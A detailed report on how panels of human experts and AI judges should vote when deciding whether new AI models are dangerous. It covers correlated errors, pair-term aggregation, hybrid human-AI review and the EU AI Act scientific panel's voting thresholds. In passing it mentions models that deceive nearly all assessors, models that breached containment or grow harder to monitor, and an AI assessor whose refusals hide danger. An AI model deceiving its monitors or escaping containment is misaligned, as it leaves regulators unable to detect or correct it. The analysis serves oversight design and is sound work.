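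This works only when the members are comparably good. Chen also formed every trio from 15 models of mixed quality. On average, the majority was ten points less accurate than the trio's best member on the hard test and two points less on an easier mixture of questions. Two weak models can outvote a strong one even when their weaknesses differ.

Chen's larger study, of 67 models from 21 providers, concerns a limit on every panel. When all the members are wrong, no rule that returns one member's answer can be right, whether it takes a vote or picks one model for each question. With β for the share of cases on which every member is wrong, accuracy can't exceed

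$$1-\beta$$

All 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, so β, the share of problems on which every model failed, was 5.2%. Any method of choosing among the models' answers could therefore have been right on at most 94.8% of the problems. The best single model scored 83.6%.

Pairwise correlations don't determine β. The two panels in the earlier example have the same competence and correlation, but all three assessors are wrong in 20% of cases on one panel and 10% on the other. A one-factor statistical model fitted to Chen's 67 AI models predicted that all of them would fail on 2.1% of problems, less than half the true rate. The gap widened as Chen added AI models, which would happen if they all failed on some problems for the same reason.

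An organiser should therefore use test questions with known answers to count the cases on which every assessor fails. The count can depend on whether the test offers a choice of answers. Each of the 130 multiple-choice science questions that Chen analysed was answered correctly by at least one model. When the models had to write their own answers to questions from the same test, they all failed on the same 10 of 79. Even with only three possible answers, the nine judges above all failed on 5.1% of sentence pairs.

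### Using the pattern of agreement

A rule can escape Chen's ceiling if it sometimes rejects a unanimous answer. The rule described earlier from Balasubramanian and colleagues, with its extra term for each pair of judges, can do this. The underlying *Ising model* comes from physics, where it describes magnets whose atoms tend to align with their neighbours. Write $J_i=1$ if judge *i* says "alert" and 0 otherwise. The log-odds of danger are then

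$$b_0+\sum_i a_iJ_i+\sum_{i<k}b_{ik}J_iJ_k$$

The first two terms form an ordinary weighted vote. The pair term $b_{ik}$ adjusts the total when judges *i* and *k* both vote "alert".

Suppose two judges each catch 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 20% of safe ones. Their errors on dangerous models are independent, but the same harmless quirks in safe models tend to mislead both judges, so both flag the same 15% of safe models.

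| Verdicts | Share of dangerous models | Share of safe models | Odds of danger multiplied by | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both "alert" | 64% | 15% | 4.3 | 16 |
| One of each | 32% | 10% | 3.2 | 1 |
| Both "no alert" | 4% | 75% | 1/19 | 1/16 |

A split, where only one of the two judges raises an alert, is almost as strong a warning as two alerts, because these judges seldom disagree about a safe model. In the formula, each alert adds 4.1 to the log-odds, but the pair term subtracts 3.8 when both judges raise one. A weighted vote that assumes the judges are independent would overrate two alerts and ignore a split.

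Balasubramanian and colleagues tested the method with six AI judges on three tasks: whether a passage answers a question, whether a comment is toxic, and whether a summary is accurate.

| Rule | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 80% | 69% | 60% |
| Weighted majority | 82% | 72% | 61% |
| Pair terms, the same for both true answers | 88% | 77% | 64% |
| Pair terms that differ with the true answer | 90% | 79% | 68% |

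The most flexible rule beat weighted majority by seven or eight points, a much larger gain than any weighting achieved in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. *Nine Judges* argues that no weighting scheme can extract a third independent vote from judges with about two effective votes. Even if that is true, the judges' verdicts may still contain useful information that the tested methods missed. Those methods give each judge one weight or one set of error rates, and none treats the pattern of agreement among judges as evidence.

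The two results are hard to compare directly because the tasks and most of the judges differ. Balasubramanian and colleagues also compared their method with voting rules, so their experiment doesn't show whether the best single judge would have done as well as the panel.

The pair terms require extra data. With six judges, the most flexible rule has 43 numbers to estimate, compared with 13 for a weighted vote with separate error rates for the two true answers. The experiments used between 1,000 and 3,000 items to estimate these numbers, and none of the items needed a known answer. A company that monitors thousands of transcripts a day could easily collect that many, but a panel that assesses a few dozen new models a year would have too few items and would do better to limit the correlations when choosing its members.

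### When correlations differ between safe and dangerous cases

In the example of the two judges, errors were correlated on safe models but independent on dangerous ones. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) works out how such differences affect the best threshold. It uses the one-factor model from the discussion of shared errors, but with a separate hidden correlation for each kind of case. The panels in the paper approve or reject proposals, so a "no alert" corresponds to an approval.

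They combine the base rate π and the two costs into one number:

$$\kappa=\frac{\pi\,C_m}{(1-\pi)\,C_f}$$

Lowering the threshold from *k* + 1 alerts to *k* changes the decision only when there are exactly *k* alerts. It is worth doing if

$$\kappa\;\frac{P(k\text{ alerts}\mid\text{dangerous})}{P(k\text{ alerts}\mid\text{safe})}>1$$

In the panel of nine with competence 0.8, each extra alert multiplies the fraction by 16 if votes are independent. When voters share errors, some extra alerts multiply it by much less. The table gives the best thresholds for this panel when 10% of models are dangerous and the hidden correlation is either 0 or 0.4.

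| Where errors are correlated | Miss as bad as a false alarm | Miss 20 times as bad | Miss 1,000 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| On safe models only | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| On dangerous models only | 6 | 4 | Always alert |
| On both | 8 | 4 | Always alert |

When assessors' votes are correlated on safe models, a large number of alerts is less convincing, because one harmless oddity can trigger alerts from most of the panel. A small number of alerts is also less reassuring if votes are correlated on dangerous models, because the model may be one that deceives nearly all the assessors. With this correlation, the chance of danger is 1 in 266 even if none of the nine assessors raises an alert. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, that chance is too high to clear any model on the panel's votes alone.

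Correlations that differ between good and bad cases can also produce the paradox of unanimity. Li and Hai show that if correlation is sufficiently higher on bad cases, a unanimous approval by nine judges is weaker evidence than an approval by eight of the nine. This is because a bad case that one judge wrongly approves tends to be approved by all of them, while a good case usually gets at least one mistaken objection. With correlation only on dangerous models, a unanimous verdict is still the stronger evidence, but the last vote adds almost nothing: eight "no alert" verdicts out of nine multiply the odds of safety by 27, and nine multiply them by 30.

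To measure these correlations, Li and Hai asked 28 language models to approve or reject 1,557 items with known correct answers. The items were factual claims, worked solutions to mathematics problems, short computer programs, and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Many of the bad items contained a deliberate error, such as a wrong number that carried through to the final answer. Each model judged every item four times, for a total of 174,384 votes. Li and Hai then estimated the hidden correlation between each pair of models, separately for good and bad items.

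Among open-weight models (which anyone can download) from different families, the correlation averaged 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones. These averages are almost equal, but the correlation for an individual pair of models could differ considerably between good and bad items, so there is no general rule for which way an organiser should adjust the threshold. Repeated votes from the same model had a median correlation of 1.00, and taking the majority of three such votes brought almost no improvement.

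Most of the correlations between different families lay between 0.24 and 0.85. Li and Hai put these two values into the formula for the error floor. For assessors with competence 0.8, who are wrong 20% of the time, they found that between 21% and 90% of a single assessor's error remains however large the panel is. The error rate would fall from 20% to 4.3% at best with the lower correlation, and only to 18% with the higher one. These figures describe a hypothetical panel of identical assessors, but the wide range shows that the error floor depends heavily on which models the organiser picks.

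Accounting for correlations also improved decisions, though less than accounting for costs did. Li and Hai estimated everything from half the items and tested thresholds on the other half, with κ between 0.25 and 4. Simple majority had an average loss of 60.25 on their scale. Choosing the threshold by cost, while assuming independence, reduced the loss to 52.50. Accounting for the correlations as well reduced it further to 50.77 and changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases.

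The correlations may matter more where a miss would be catastrophic. In the running example, κ is 111 if a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. That is far outside the range Li and Hai tested, and at that value the correlation on dangerous models made the panel's votes useless. Correlations are also hardest to measure in such cases. Li and Hai could not estimate them for judges who approved or rejected nearly everything, and an assessor who rarely misses a dangerous model leaves few errors to compare.

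### A human, an AI judge and a tie-breaker

Adding people to a panel of AI models might bring in errors of a different kind. The usual arrangement gives up much of this benefit, because the AI gives advice and a person who has seen it decides. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested an alternative called the *hybrid confirmation tree*:

1. A person and an AI judge the case separately.
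2. If they agree, their answer stands.
3. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, decides.

If the person's competence is $p_H$, the AI's is $p_{AI}$ and all errors are independent, the tree is right with probability

$$p_Hp_{AI}+p_H(1-p_{AI})\,p_H+(1-p_H)\,p_{AI}\,p_H$$

The terms cover the cases in which the first person and the AI are both right, only the person is right, and only the AI is right. In the last two cases, the second person must also be right for the final answer to be right. Their sum equals the accuracy of a majority vote among the two people and the AI. The tree uses fewer votes because it skips the third whenever that vote couldn't change the result.

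The accuracy of a person with AI advice depends on how well they can tell good advice from bad. Let *h* be the chance that they accept correct advice that contradicts their own view, and *f* the chance that they accept wrong advice. Their accuracy is

$$p_Hp_{AI}+p_H(1-p_{AI})(1-f)+(1-p_H)\,p_{AI}\,h$$

Berger and colleagues compared the two arrangements on ten existing data sets, with more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. The cases included skin lesions, colonoscopy images, faked videos and the risk that an offender would be rearrested. The tree was more accurate on all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 points, and by 4.45 points on the pooled data.

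People with AI advice mostly stuck to their first answer. When they had disagreed with a correct AI, they changed their minds only 34% of the time. Tie-breakers who hadn't seen the AI's answer sided with a correct AI 71% of the time. But they rejected a wrong AI only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people with AI advice. This suggests that the same cases tend to mislead people and AI systems.

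If people have competence 0.7 and the AI 0.8, then with the measured rates the tree is right 79.6% of the time and a person with AI advice 75.4%, a difference close to the pooled result. If all errors were independent, the tree would be right 82.6% of the time.

In this example the measured tree is slightly less accurate than the AI alone. Even with independent errors, the tree beats the AI only if

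$$\frac{p_{AI}}{1-p_{AI}}<\left(\frac{p_H}{1-p_H}\right)^2$$

This is the earlier condition for not letting one expert decide alone. If people have competence 0.7, an AI with competence above 0.845 is more accurate alone. As AI judges improve, an organiser may have to justify human votes on grounds other than accuracy, such as accountability. When people did little better than chance at spotting fake hotel reviews, the tree did worse than advice in three of the conditions in which the AI explained its advice.

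The tree needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. It makes sense to save the best experts for this role, because they then see only the disputed cases. People in the least accurate third gained 17 points over AI advice when someone from the most accurate third broke their ties.

When the AI was wrong, the tree was about 12 percentage points less accurate than people with AI advice. The tree was still more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time, but a regulator may care most about the rare dangerous model that AI judges fail to recognise. A panel could miss fewer of these models by raising an alert if either of the first two assessors wants one. If the assessors have competences of 0.7 and 0.8 and their errors are independent, this rule would miss 6% of dangerous models instead of the tree's 17.4%, but it would flag 44% of safe ones.

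### How people respond to a panel of AIs

An organiser might instead show a person the verdicts of several AI judges and let that person decide. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, studied this with 348 people recruited online. Participants predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a person would want a second date. They gave a first answer, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, and then gave a final answer. Each AI was a simple statistical model that was right on exactly 70% of the test cases. A language model put each AI's reasons into words.

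Small panels of AIs made people more accurate than a single AI did, but larger panels did not improve accuracy further. People relied too heavily on the advice when the AIs largely agreed. One dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform, but wide disagreement confused people.

People are most inclined to follow AI judges who all agree, which is a problem when the judges' errors are correlated. The nine judges above were unanimously wrong hundreds of times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Experts may resist the pressure to agree better than online participants guessing about strangers' incomes. An organiser can avoid much of the problem by recording each expert's verdict before showing them any AI verdicts, and counting that first verdict in the vote.

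## Voting rules that expert panels use in regulation

The European Union's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, much like the panel in the running example. The panel can send a formal warning, called a *qualified alert*, to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets how the panel is made up and how many of its members must agree before it can act.

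### Who sits on the scientific panel

The Commission selects at most 60 applicants to serve renewable two-year terms on the panel. It filled all 60 places in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). If there are suitable applicants, each EU country, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway must have between one and three nationals on the panel. At least four fifths of the members must come from these countries. The Commission's published list has 49 members from them and 11 from elsewhere, including Canada, the United States and China.

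Members may not work for an AI provider, or have a contract with one, in a way that could affect their independence. They must also declare any interest that might reasonably seem to compromise them, including relevant interests of close family, and the declarations are public.

The Commission considers expertise when it selects members and when it chooses a *rapporteur* to lead a task and two contributors to help. Expertise does not affect how much a member's vote counts. The regulation never states that each member has one vote, but it expresses every threshold as a number or share of members, so all votes count equally. With 60 members, the thresholds are as follows.

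| Action | Members needed | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a hearing with outside groups | 3 | The chair |
| Ask for a provider's documents | 20 (one third) | The AI Office, which must give reasons |
| Issue a qualified alert | 31 (a majority) | The AI Office, which can close the alert |
| Adopt rules of procedure | 31 (a majority) | The panel's secretariat, which must agree to them |

Asking for documents takes fewer votes than issuing an alert, which is sensible because a needless request does less harm than a needless warning. The regulation's preamble justifies the majority requirement for alerts by citing their "possible implications" for the provider. But 20 members who want documents can't ask for them directly. Only a rapporteur appointed for one of the panel's tasks can submit the request, and the panel doesn't appoint its own rapporteurs.

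### Absence counts as a "no"

An alert needs the support of a majority of all the panel's members, not just of those who vote. At least 31 members must support it, so if 40 vote, it needs 77.5% of the votes. If only 30 take part, the panel cannot issue an alert even if all of them support it.

A threshold of 31 is reasonable when everybody votes. For 60 independent assessors with competence 0.8 and a 10% base rate of danger, the threshold formula gives 31 if a miss is as bad as a false alarm, and 29 if it is 1,000 times as bad. If only 40 of them vote, the formula gives 21 and 19 respectively. The table shows how often such a panel would miss a dangerous model if it still needed 31 votes. The last column uses the one-factor model of shared errors with a hidden correlation of 0.4.

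| Members who vote | Share who must say "alert" | Dangerous models missed, independent errors | Missed, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 52% | 1 in 5 million | 10% |
| 50 | 62% | 0.09% | 17% |
| 40 | 77.5% | 27% | 33% |
| 35 | 89% | 86% | 52% |

Members of a real panel will share some errors, so a miss rate of one in five million is not credible, but the miss rate rises steeply with absences in both columns. At 35 voters, shared errors reduce the miss rate, because assessors who tend to be wrong together also tend to be right together, which makes near-unanimous votes more common. The threshold for requesting documents is much less sensitive to absences. It requires 20 votes, which is still only half of those present when 20 members are away.

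Some features of the regulation could make absences common. Members may not delegate their responsibilities, so they probably cannot send a substitute to vote. The Commission pays members only when they serve as rapporteur or contributor on a task that the AI Office has requested. They get no fee for reading a long file and voting on a colleague's alert, although they sign a commitment to give their work the effort it needs. The panel already holds online meetings, which should reduce absences.

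Conflicts of interest can make an alert harder to pass. Suppose ten members have ties to the provider under review and step aside. The alert then needs 31 of the remaining 50 votes, or 62%, so each withdrawal has the same effect as a vote against the alert. The regulation makes the secretariat responsible for managing conflicts, but it doesn't exclude members who step aside from the total used to calculate the majority.

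Absences also make it easier for an outsider to block an alert. With full attendance, a provider would have to persuade 30 members to vote "no", and they would come from at least ten countries because the panel has at most three members from any country. If 20 members are absent, ten "no" votes are enough.

### What the members vote on and what they have seen

The European Commission's *Article 90* sets out two grounds on which the panel can issue an alert. The panel must have "reason to suspect" either that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the Act's conditions for posing *systemic risk*. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that the Act presumes a model meets those conditions if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Measuring the computation used in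 training can therefore be enough to establish the second ground, while the first is likely to involve judgement about what a model could do and who might be harmed.

"Reason to suspect" is a lower standard than "more likely than not", but it doesn't specify a probability. Two members who both put the probability of a serious risk at 20% might disagree about whether that is reason to suspect one. If most members apply a low standard, each "alert" verdict is weaker evidence, which makes a majority requirement easier to defend.

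Members may also support an alert for different reasons, without a majority suspecting any one danger. The regulation requires a majority only for the decision to issue the alert, so the panel can vote on that decision alone. The alert must describe the relevant facts and give reasons, which the panel could do by explaining each suspicion.

More seriously, most members may not have seen the best evidence. If the Commission obtains confidential documents from a provider at the panel's request, only the rapporteur and the contributors, normally three people in total, can read them. An alert based on the documents needs at least 28 more votes from members who have to rely on what those three can tell them.

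In the extreme case, the other 57 members follow the majority of the three readers, and the panel is no more accurate than a panel of three. A vote of 60 to 0 would then carry no more information than a vote of 3 to 0. The restriction protects trade secrets, which could do real damage if leaked, but it makes the size of the majority a poor guide to the strength of the evidence.

### What the AI Office must do with an alert

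The AI Office has two weeks to evaluate an alert and decide whether to use its powers. It can demand information from the provider, evaluate the model or require the provider to take measures. If it decides to do none of these, it must close the alert. It must inform the AI Board, which represents the EU's member states, before it acts. Once it acts, the panel's secretariat appoints a rapporteur and two contributors to advise the Commission.

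The AI Office can delay the two-week deadline by asking for more information at any time before it decides, because the alert then doesn't count as complete until that information arrives. The regulation doesn't limit how often the Office can do this.

The AI Office also has two weeks to process a request for documents, subject to the same exception. The rapporteur has to show that the panel can't complete its task without the documents, and the AI Office can refuse if it thinks the request is unnecessary or disproportionate. After the documents arrive, the AI Office can still withhold them from the rapporteur if it foresees a risk to confidentiality or data security.

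The AI Office must tell the panel why it has refused a request for documents, and must report regularly to the AI Board on the requests it receives. The regulation does not require it to explain why it has closed an alert. This seems the wrong way round, since an alert has more votes behind it and concerns a more serious matter. The lack of an explanation also makes the panel's accuracy harder to measure, because members may never learn whether the AI Office thought they were wrong or had some other reason not to act.

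A panel whose alerts go to a second decision-maker can use a lower threshold. If the panel wrongly raises an alert about 5% of safe models, and the AI Office acts on one in five of those alerts, only 1% of safe models face measures. But this second check also limits how much a better voting rule can achieve. If the AI Office acts on 80% of justified alerts, the alerts will not lead to measures against a fifth of dangerous models, even if the panel flags every one.

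### Silence counts as a "yes" on the AI Board

The European Artificial Intelligence Board issues opinions and recommendations on how to apply the EU's AI Act. Under the rules it adopted (European Artificial Intelligence Board, 2024), each member state has one vote, whatever its population, and the AI Office has none. The Board tries to reach consensus, which the chair can declare if nobody objects. Any member can instead ask for a formal vote, and passing it requires a majority of all members, or 14 of the 27 states.

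The Board can also decide by written procedure. The AI Office sends out a document with a deadline of at least five working days. The proposal still needs the support of 14 states, but a state that doesn't reply in time counts as agreeing.

Suppose ten states oppose a draft opinion and the other 17 have no strong view. In a written vote, the ten object, the 17 stay silent, and the draft passes by 17 to 10 because silence counts as approval. In a formal vote at a meeting, it passes only if at least 14 of the 17 vote for it. The states' views are the same in both cases, so whoever chooses the procedure can decide the result. Only the chair and the AI Office may propose a written vote. A majority of the Board can stop one and demand a meeting, but that takes 14 states, which is enough to defeat the proposal outright.

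Counting silence as agreement is reasonable for routine documents, where the main risk is that busy officials cause delays. Member states may also appoint an alternate to attend and vote for them, which members of the scientific panel can't do. The Board is therefore better protected against absences than the panel, and its voting rules treat them more leniently.

The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) reports that the Board endorsed new rules of procedure on 18 November 2026. The new rules will apply from the Board's next meeting, expected in early March. The report describes one change, that the Board will elect its chair for two years, and doesn't mention written votes.

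The scientific panel could adopt a silence rule of its own, because the European Commission's regulation requires the panel's rules of procedure to include voting rules, "including through silence procedure". The regulation does not settle whether silent members could legally count towards the majority needed for an alert. Counting them would have a large effect, as the table shows for a panel of 60.

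| Members who vote | "Alert" votes needed if absence is a "no" | If only votes cast count | If silence is a "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 31 | 31 | 31 |
| 50 | 31 | 26 | 21 |
| 40 | 31 | 21 | 11 |
| 30 | Impossible | 16 | 1 |

With 40 voters, the share needed for an alert is 77.5% under the first rule and 27.5% under the last. If the voters are independent and each has competence 0.8, the first rule misses 27% of dangerous models, while the last misses almost none but flags 16% of safe ones. Both rules let the 20 missing verdicts affect the result, even though those verdicts contain no evidence. Counting only the votes cast avoids this, but without a minimum number of voters, a handful of members could issue an alert on a day when few others took part.

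### The panel's first six months

The panel's influence has so far come mainly through advice. It held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers had lost control of models. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes how the panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies had to list every time their models had breached containment, say whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had changed as a result. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the Commission asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

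These were the AI Office's own requests, so the panel could shape them without gathering 20 votes. This cooperation may often get information faster than a formal request would, but it depends on the AI Office wanting the panel's help. The formal thresholds matter most when the two disagree.

On 23 November the members met in person for the first time and discussed the scope of their initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, harmful manipulation, chemical and biological threats, and loss of control. Neither the Commission's account of that meeting nor the panel's own page, as updated on 5 November, mentions an alert or rules of procedure. The regulation's list of documents to publish includes the rules of procedure but doesn't specifically include alerts, so an alert could exist without an announcement. The Act's Advisory Forum, which represents companies, civil society and academia and was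 appointed at the same time, adopted its rules on 16 November, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*.

Until the panel publishes its rules, outsiders can't know how it will treat members who don't respond or who step aside. It would do better to settle these points before its first contested alert, while members can't yet tell which side a rule would favour.

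### Why every member has the same vote

Neither the scientific panel's regulation nor the AI Board's 2024 rules weight votes by competence. This is easy to understand for the Board, whose members represent governments. The scientific panel's members sit in a personal capacity and judge a partly factual question, so weighting their votes by skill would at least make sense. The regulation doesn't explain why it leaves such weights out, but there are several good reasons to do so.

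The simplest reason not to weight the panel members' votes by accuracy is that nobody has the data. The panel has existed only since June 2026 and has no record of alerts that turned out to be right or wrong. Such a record would grow slowly, since alerts will probably be rare and some will concern risks that never become visible. Without it, the organiser would have to set weights from reputation or seniority, which might not reflect accuracy. Test questions, as in Cooke's method, could provide a record sooner, but only if they required the same skill as judging a frontier model.

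Equal votes also protect the panel's independence. The Commission already selects the members, appoints the chair and assigns the tasks. If it also set the weights, it could reduce the influence of members whose warnings it found inconvenient, and even honestly set weights would invite that suspicion. A provider facing an alert could challenge it by disputing the test used to weight the members' votes. Weights could also undo the geographical balance that the nationality limits are meant to secure, if the highest scores went to members from a few countries.

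The strongest argument for weighting votes is that the panel is deliberately varied. It includes specialists in cyberattacks, biological threats and the measurement of computing power, and no one is expert in all of these. Suppose 12 members have competence 0.9 on a question about pathogens and the other 48 have competence 0.6. With log-odds weights, the 12 specialists would outvote the other 48. With equal votes, they would need 19 of the others to join them for a majority. Because the specialists change with the subject, the panel would need a separate set of weights for each kind of risk.

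Even here, attendance would matter more than weights. If all 60 members vote and their errors are independent, the unweighted panel misses only about 0.6% of dangerous models, so weights could lower its miss rate by less than one percentage point. If a third of each group is absent, the panel misses about 92%, because the 40 remaining members seldom cast the 31 "alert" votes needed. If the rule required only a majority of the votes cast, the same 40 members would miss about 2%.

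## Setting and auditing a voting rule for AI oversight

A regulator that sets up a new panel can settle most of these points before the first vote. Suppose a regulator appoints twelve assessors to decide whether new AI models need further restrictions before release. Seven are human experts and five are AI models from different companies. The panel judges 40 new models a year. No such body exists, and the figures are illustrative.

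### The question and its answer

The regulator first needs a question more specific than "Is this model dangerous?", so that someone will later be able to answer it. It might ask, "With its planned safeguards, would the model enable people with no security training to break into at least three of ten replica hospital networks within a week?" An "alert" means yes. If any one of several dangers would justify restrictions, the question can list them all, and the assessors vote once on whether at least one is present.

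The full exercise takes months, so the panel has to predict its result from shorter tests. A separate team then runs the exercise over the following year, and its result counts as the right answer. If someone uses the released model to break into a real hospital in that time, the model counts as dangerous whatever the team found. To detect false alarms, the team also tests the models that the panel restricted, in the version that the panel judged.

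The length of follow-up affects how many misses are found. For *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms*, an Australian study of AI for breast screening, Waugh, Evans and colleagues (2023) counted cancers that doctors found at the first screening, between screenings, or at the next screening two years later. If they had stopped counting after the first screening, they could not have identified the cancers that everyone overlooked.

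### The costs of error and the threshold

Next, the regulator states how bad each kind of error is and how common it expects dangerous models to be. It is responsible for these figures because, unlike the assessors, it answers to the legislature. Suppose it decides that a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm and expects one model in ten to be dangerous. If each assessor has competence 0.8 and their errors are independent, the threshold formula requires more than 5.38 alerts, so the threshold is six.

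However, the assessors will probably share some errors. The table compares independent errors with errors that have a hidden correlation of 0.4 in the one-factor model. The cost is the total for 1,000 models, counting each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 50.

| Alerts needed | Missed, independent | Flagged, independent | Cost, independent | Missed, shared | Flagged, shared | Cost, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
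| 3 | 0.0005% | 44.2% | 398 | 1.9% | 37.2% | 430 |
| 4 | 0.006% | 20.5% | 185 | 3.5% | 27.0% | 419 |
| 5 | 0.06% | 7.3% | 68 | 5.9% | 19.3% | 466 |
| 6 | 0.4% | 1.9% | 37 | 9.1% | 13.5% | 576 |
| 7 | 1.9% | 0.4% | 101 | 13.5% | 9.1% | 755 |

The best threshold is six if errors are independent and four if they are correlated to this degree. The regulator doesn't yet know which is closer to the truth, so it starts with five. That costs 31 more than the best threshold in the first case and 47 more in the second. Choosing six would cost 157 more if errors are correlated, and choosing four would cost 148 more if they are independent.

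### Equal weights and entry requirements

All twelve assessors start with the same weight because nobody has a record of their accuracy on this question. The regulator therefore has to control quality through its choice of assessors, and existing rules for AI evaluators offer some guidance.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) describes how developers of the most capable general-purpose models can meet their safety duties under the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it must normally bring in independent external evaluators who know the risk in question, have experience of testing models and can keep information secure. For evaluation teams in general, it suggests members who have a doctorate or equivalent experience, have designed a published or widely used test, or have worked for three years in a relevant field. A developer who searches early and still finds no qualified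 evaluator may proceed without one, but must take the extra uncertainty into account.

In July 2026, the EU's AI Office presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal for scoring external evaluators on their qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The Office may still revise it. The Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) limits the exercise to evaluators that developers engage, so it doesn't cover the scientific panel or experts the Commission itself appoints.

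Several US states are also writing rules. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) describe a California law that lets organisations earn an official designation by demonstrating expertise, independence and documented methods. The law doesn't require developers to use these organisations. Illinois will require large developers to undergo annual outside audits from 2028. But Kalkar and colleagues note that the criteria and institutions needed to certify AI evaluators do not yet exist.

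Credentials like these are a reasonable condition of entry, but a doctorate doesn't show how often its holder overlooks a dangerous model. Nor can credentials be used to choose the five AI assessors, which need to be tested on cases they can't have seen in training. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology began a programme of this kind in July 2026. It tests AI models on data kept in a closed environment, which reduces the risk that developers have trained on the answers (NIST, 2026). According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the programme sets no requirements for evaluators, and its first three tasks are to analyse images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. A regulator could use the same method with cases about dangerous models.

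### When to allow unequal weights

The regulator allows unequal weights only if they pass a test it described in advance. The test questions are *known cases*, which are full case files about models whose danger the organiser has already established.

1. The auditor sets weights from a random half of the known cases.
2. On the other half, the auditor compares the decisions that the weighted and equal votes would have produced.
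3. Only the cases on which the two rules disagree count. The weighted vote must be right on at least 15 of 20 such cases, which would happen by luck about 2% of the time if the rules were equally good.
4. The weighted vote must not miss more dangerous models than the equal vote does.
5. No assessor may have more than twice the weight of another.

This test needs about 800 cases, 400 of them in the second half, if the two rules disagree on one case in 20. If they disagree on one case in five, 200 in total are enough, but that would require much larger differences in skill. The panel will therefore probably keep equal weights for years.

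### Missing verdicts and conflicts of interest

The rule counts absences, abstentions and recusals as missing verdicts and lowers the threshold for an alert when there are any, whereas under the EU scientific panel's rules a missing vote makes an alert harder to pass. Here, an alert takes five votes out of twelve, four out of ten or eleven, and three out of eight or nine. With fewer than eight verdicts, the panel postpones the vote and the developer has to wait. If errors are independent and two assessors are away, a threshold of four misses 0.09% of dangerous models, while a fixed threshold of five would miss 0.6%.

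This treatment assumes that missing verdicts contain no information. But an AI assessor may refuse to answer questions about weapons, and may refuse more often when the evidence of danger is strong. The auditor should therefore check whether verdicts are missing more often for cases known to be dangerous than for cases known to be safe. If they are, the regulator can replace that assessor or count its refusals as weak evidence of danger.

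Recusal rules usually start with financial interests. Kalkar and colleagues support barring people from assessing a company in which they or their immediate family hold shares. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many experts on frontier AI hold such shares, so this rule excludes a lot of people. An assessor with shares in a rival company also has a conflict, because an alert would delay the rival's competitor. The constructed panel therefore excludes anyone who owns part of any company whose models it might judge.

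Other ties are harder to catch. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published a standard for independent evaluators called AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises it for overlooking recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers, and for letting an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An assessor who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to be lenient even if they own no shares in it. The panel's rule therefore covers paid work for the developer in the past two years and any current job talks.

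Evaluators may also soften their findings to avoid losing access or future work. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for funding that continues even when the findings are unflattering. Kalkar and colleagues propose a separate fund that collects fees from companies, then chooses and pays the evaluators. They compare the present system with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid the agencies that rated their securities and could go elsewhere for a better rating. In the constructed example, developers pay a fee to the regulator, and assessors receive the same payment whatever their verdict.

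When the panel judges a model from a company that also supplied one of the AI assessors, it excludes that assessor. This doesn't remove all the overlap, and only measurement can reveal what remains. As elmerdata points out in *9 Judges, 2 Votes*, an evaluator can be independent of a company and still make the same errors as the system it evaluates.

### Publishing the rule

Before the first case, the regulator publishes the question, the cost figures, the base rate, the thresholds, the recusal rules and the test for unequal weights. Later changes apply only to models that developers submit after the regulator announces the change. Otherwise, a regulator that disliked an alert triggered by five votes could find a reason to raise the threshold to six after seeing the result.

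The regulator can still overrule the panel, because the vote may leave out something important. When it does, it must publish its reasons within a month, and the auditor later checks whether its overrides were right more often than the votes they replaced. If they weren't, the regulator has evidence that it should intervene less.

### Sealed verdicts and hidden cases

The audit begins with how the panel votes. Each assessor submits a sealed verdict and a probability of danger before any discussion, and the human experts submit theirs before seeing the AI models' conclusions. Each sealed verdict counts in the final vote unless the assessor changes it after the discussion and records which new fact persuaded them. The record includes both versions, so the auditor can check whether discussion corrects errors or spreads them.

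Assessors' own estimates of their accuracy would be no substitute for measuring it. *Surveying practicing firearm examiners* reports that, of 183 forensic examiners, some thought false matches were impossible in their field, while others estimated the rate at 50%. Four fifths of the examiners could not cite a source for their estimate.

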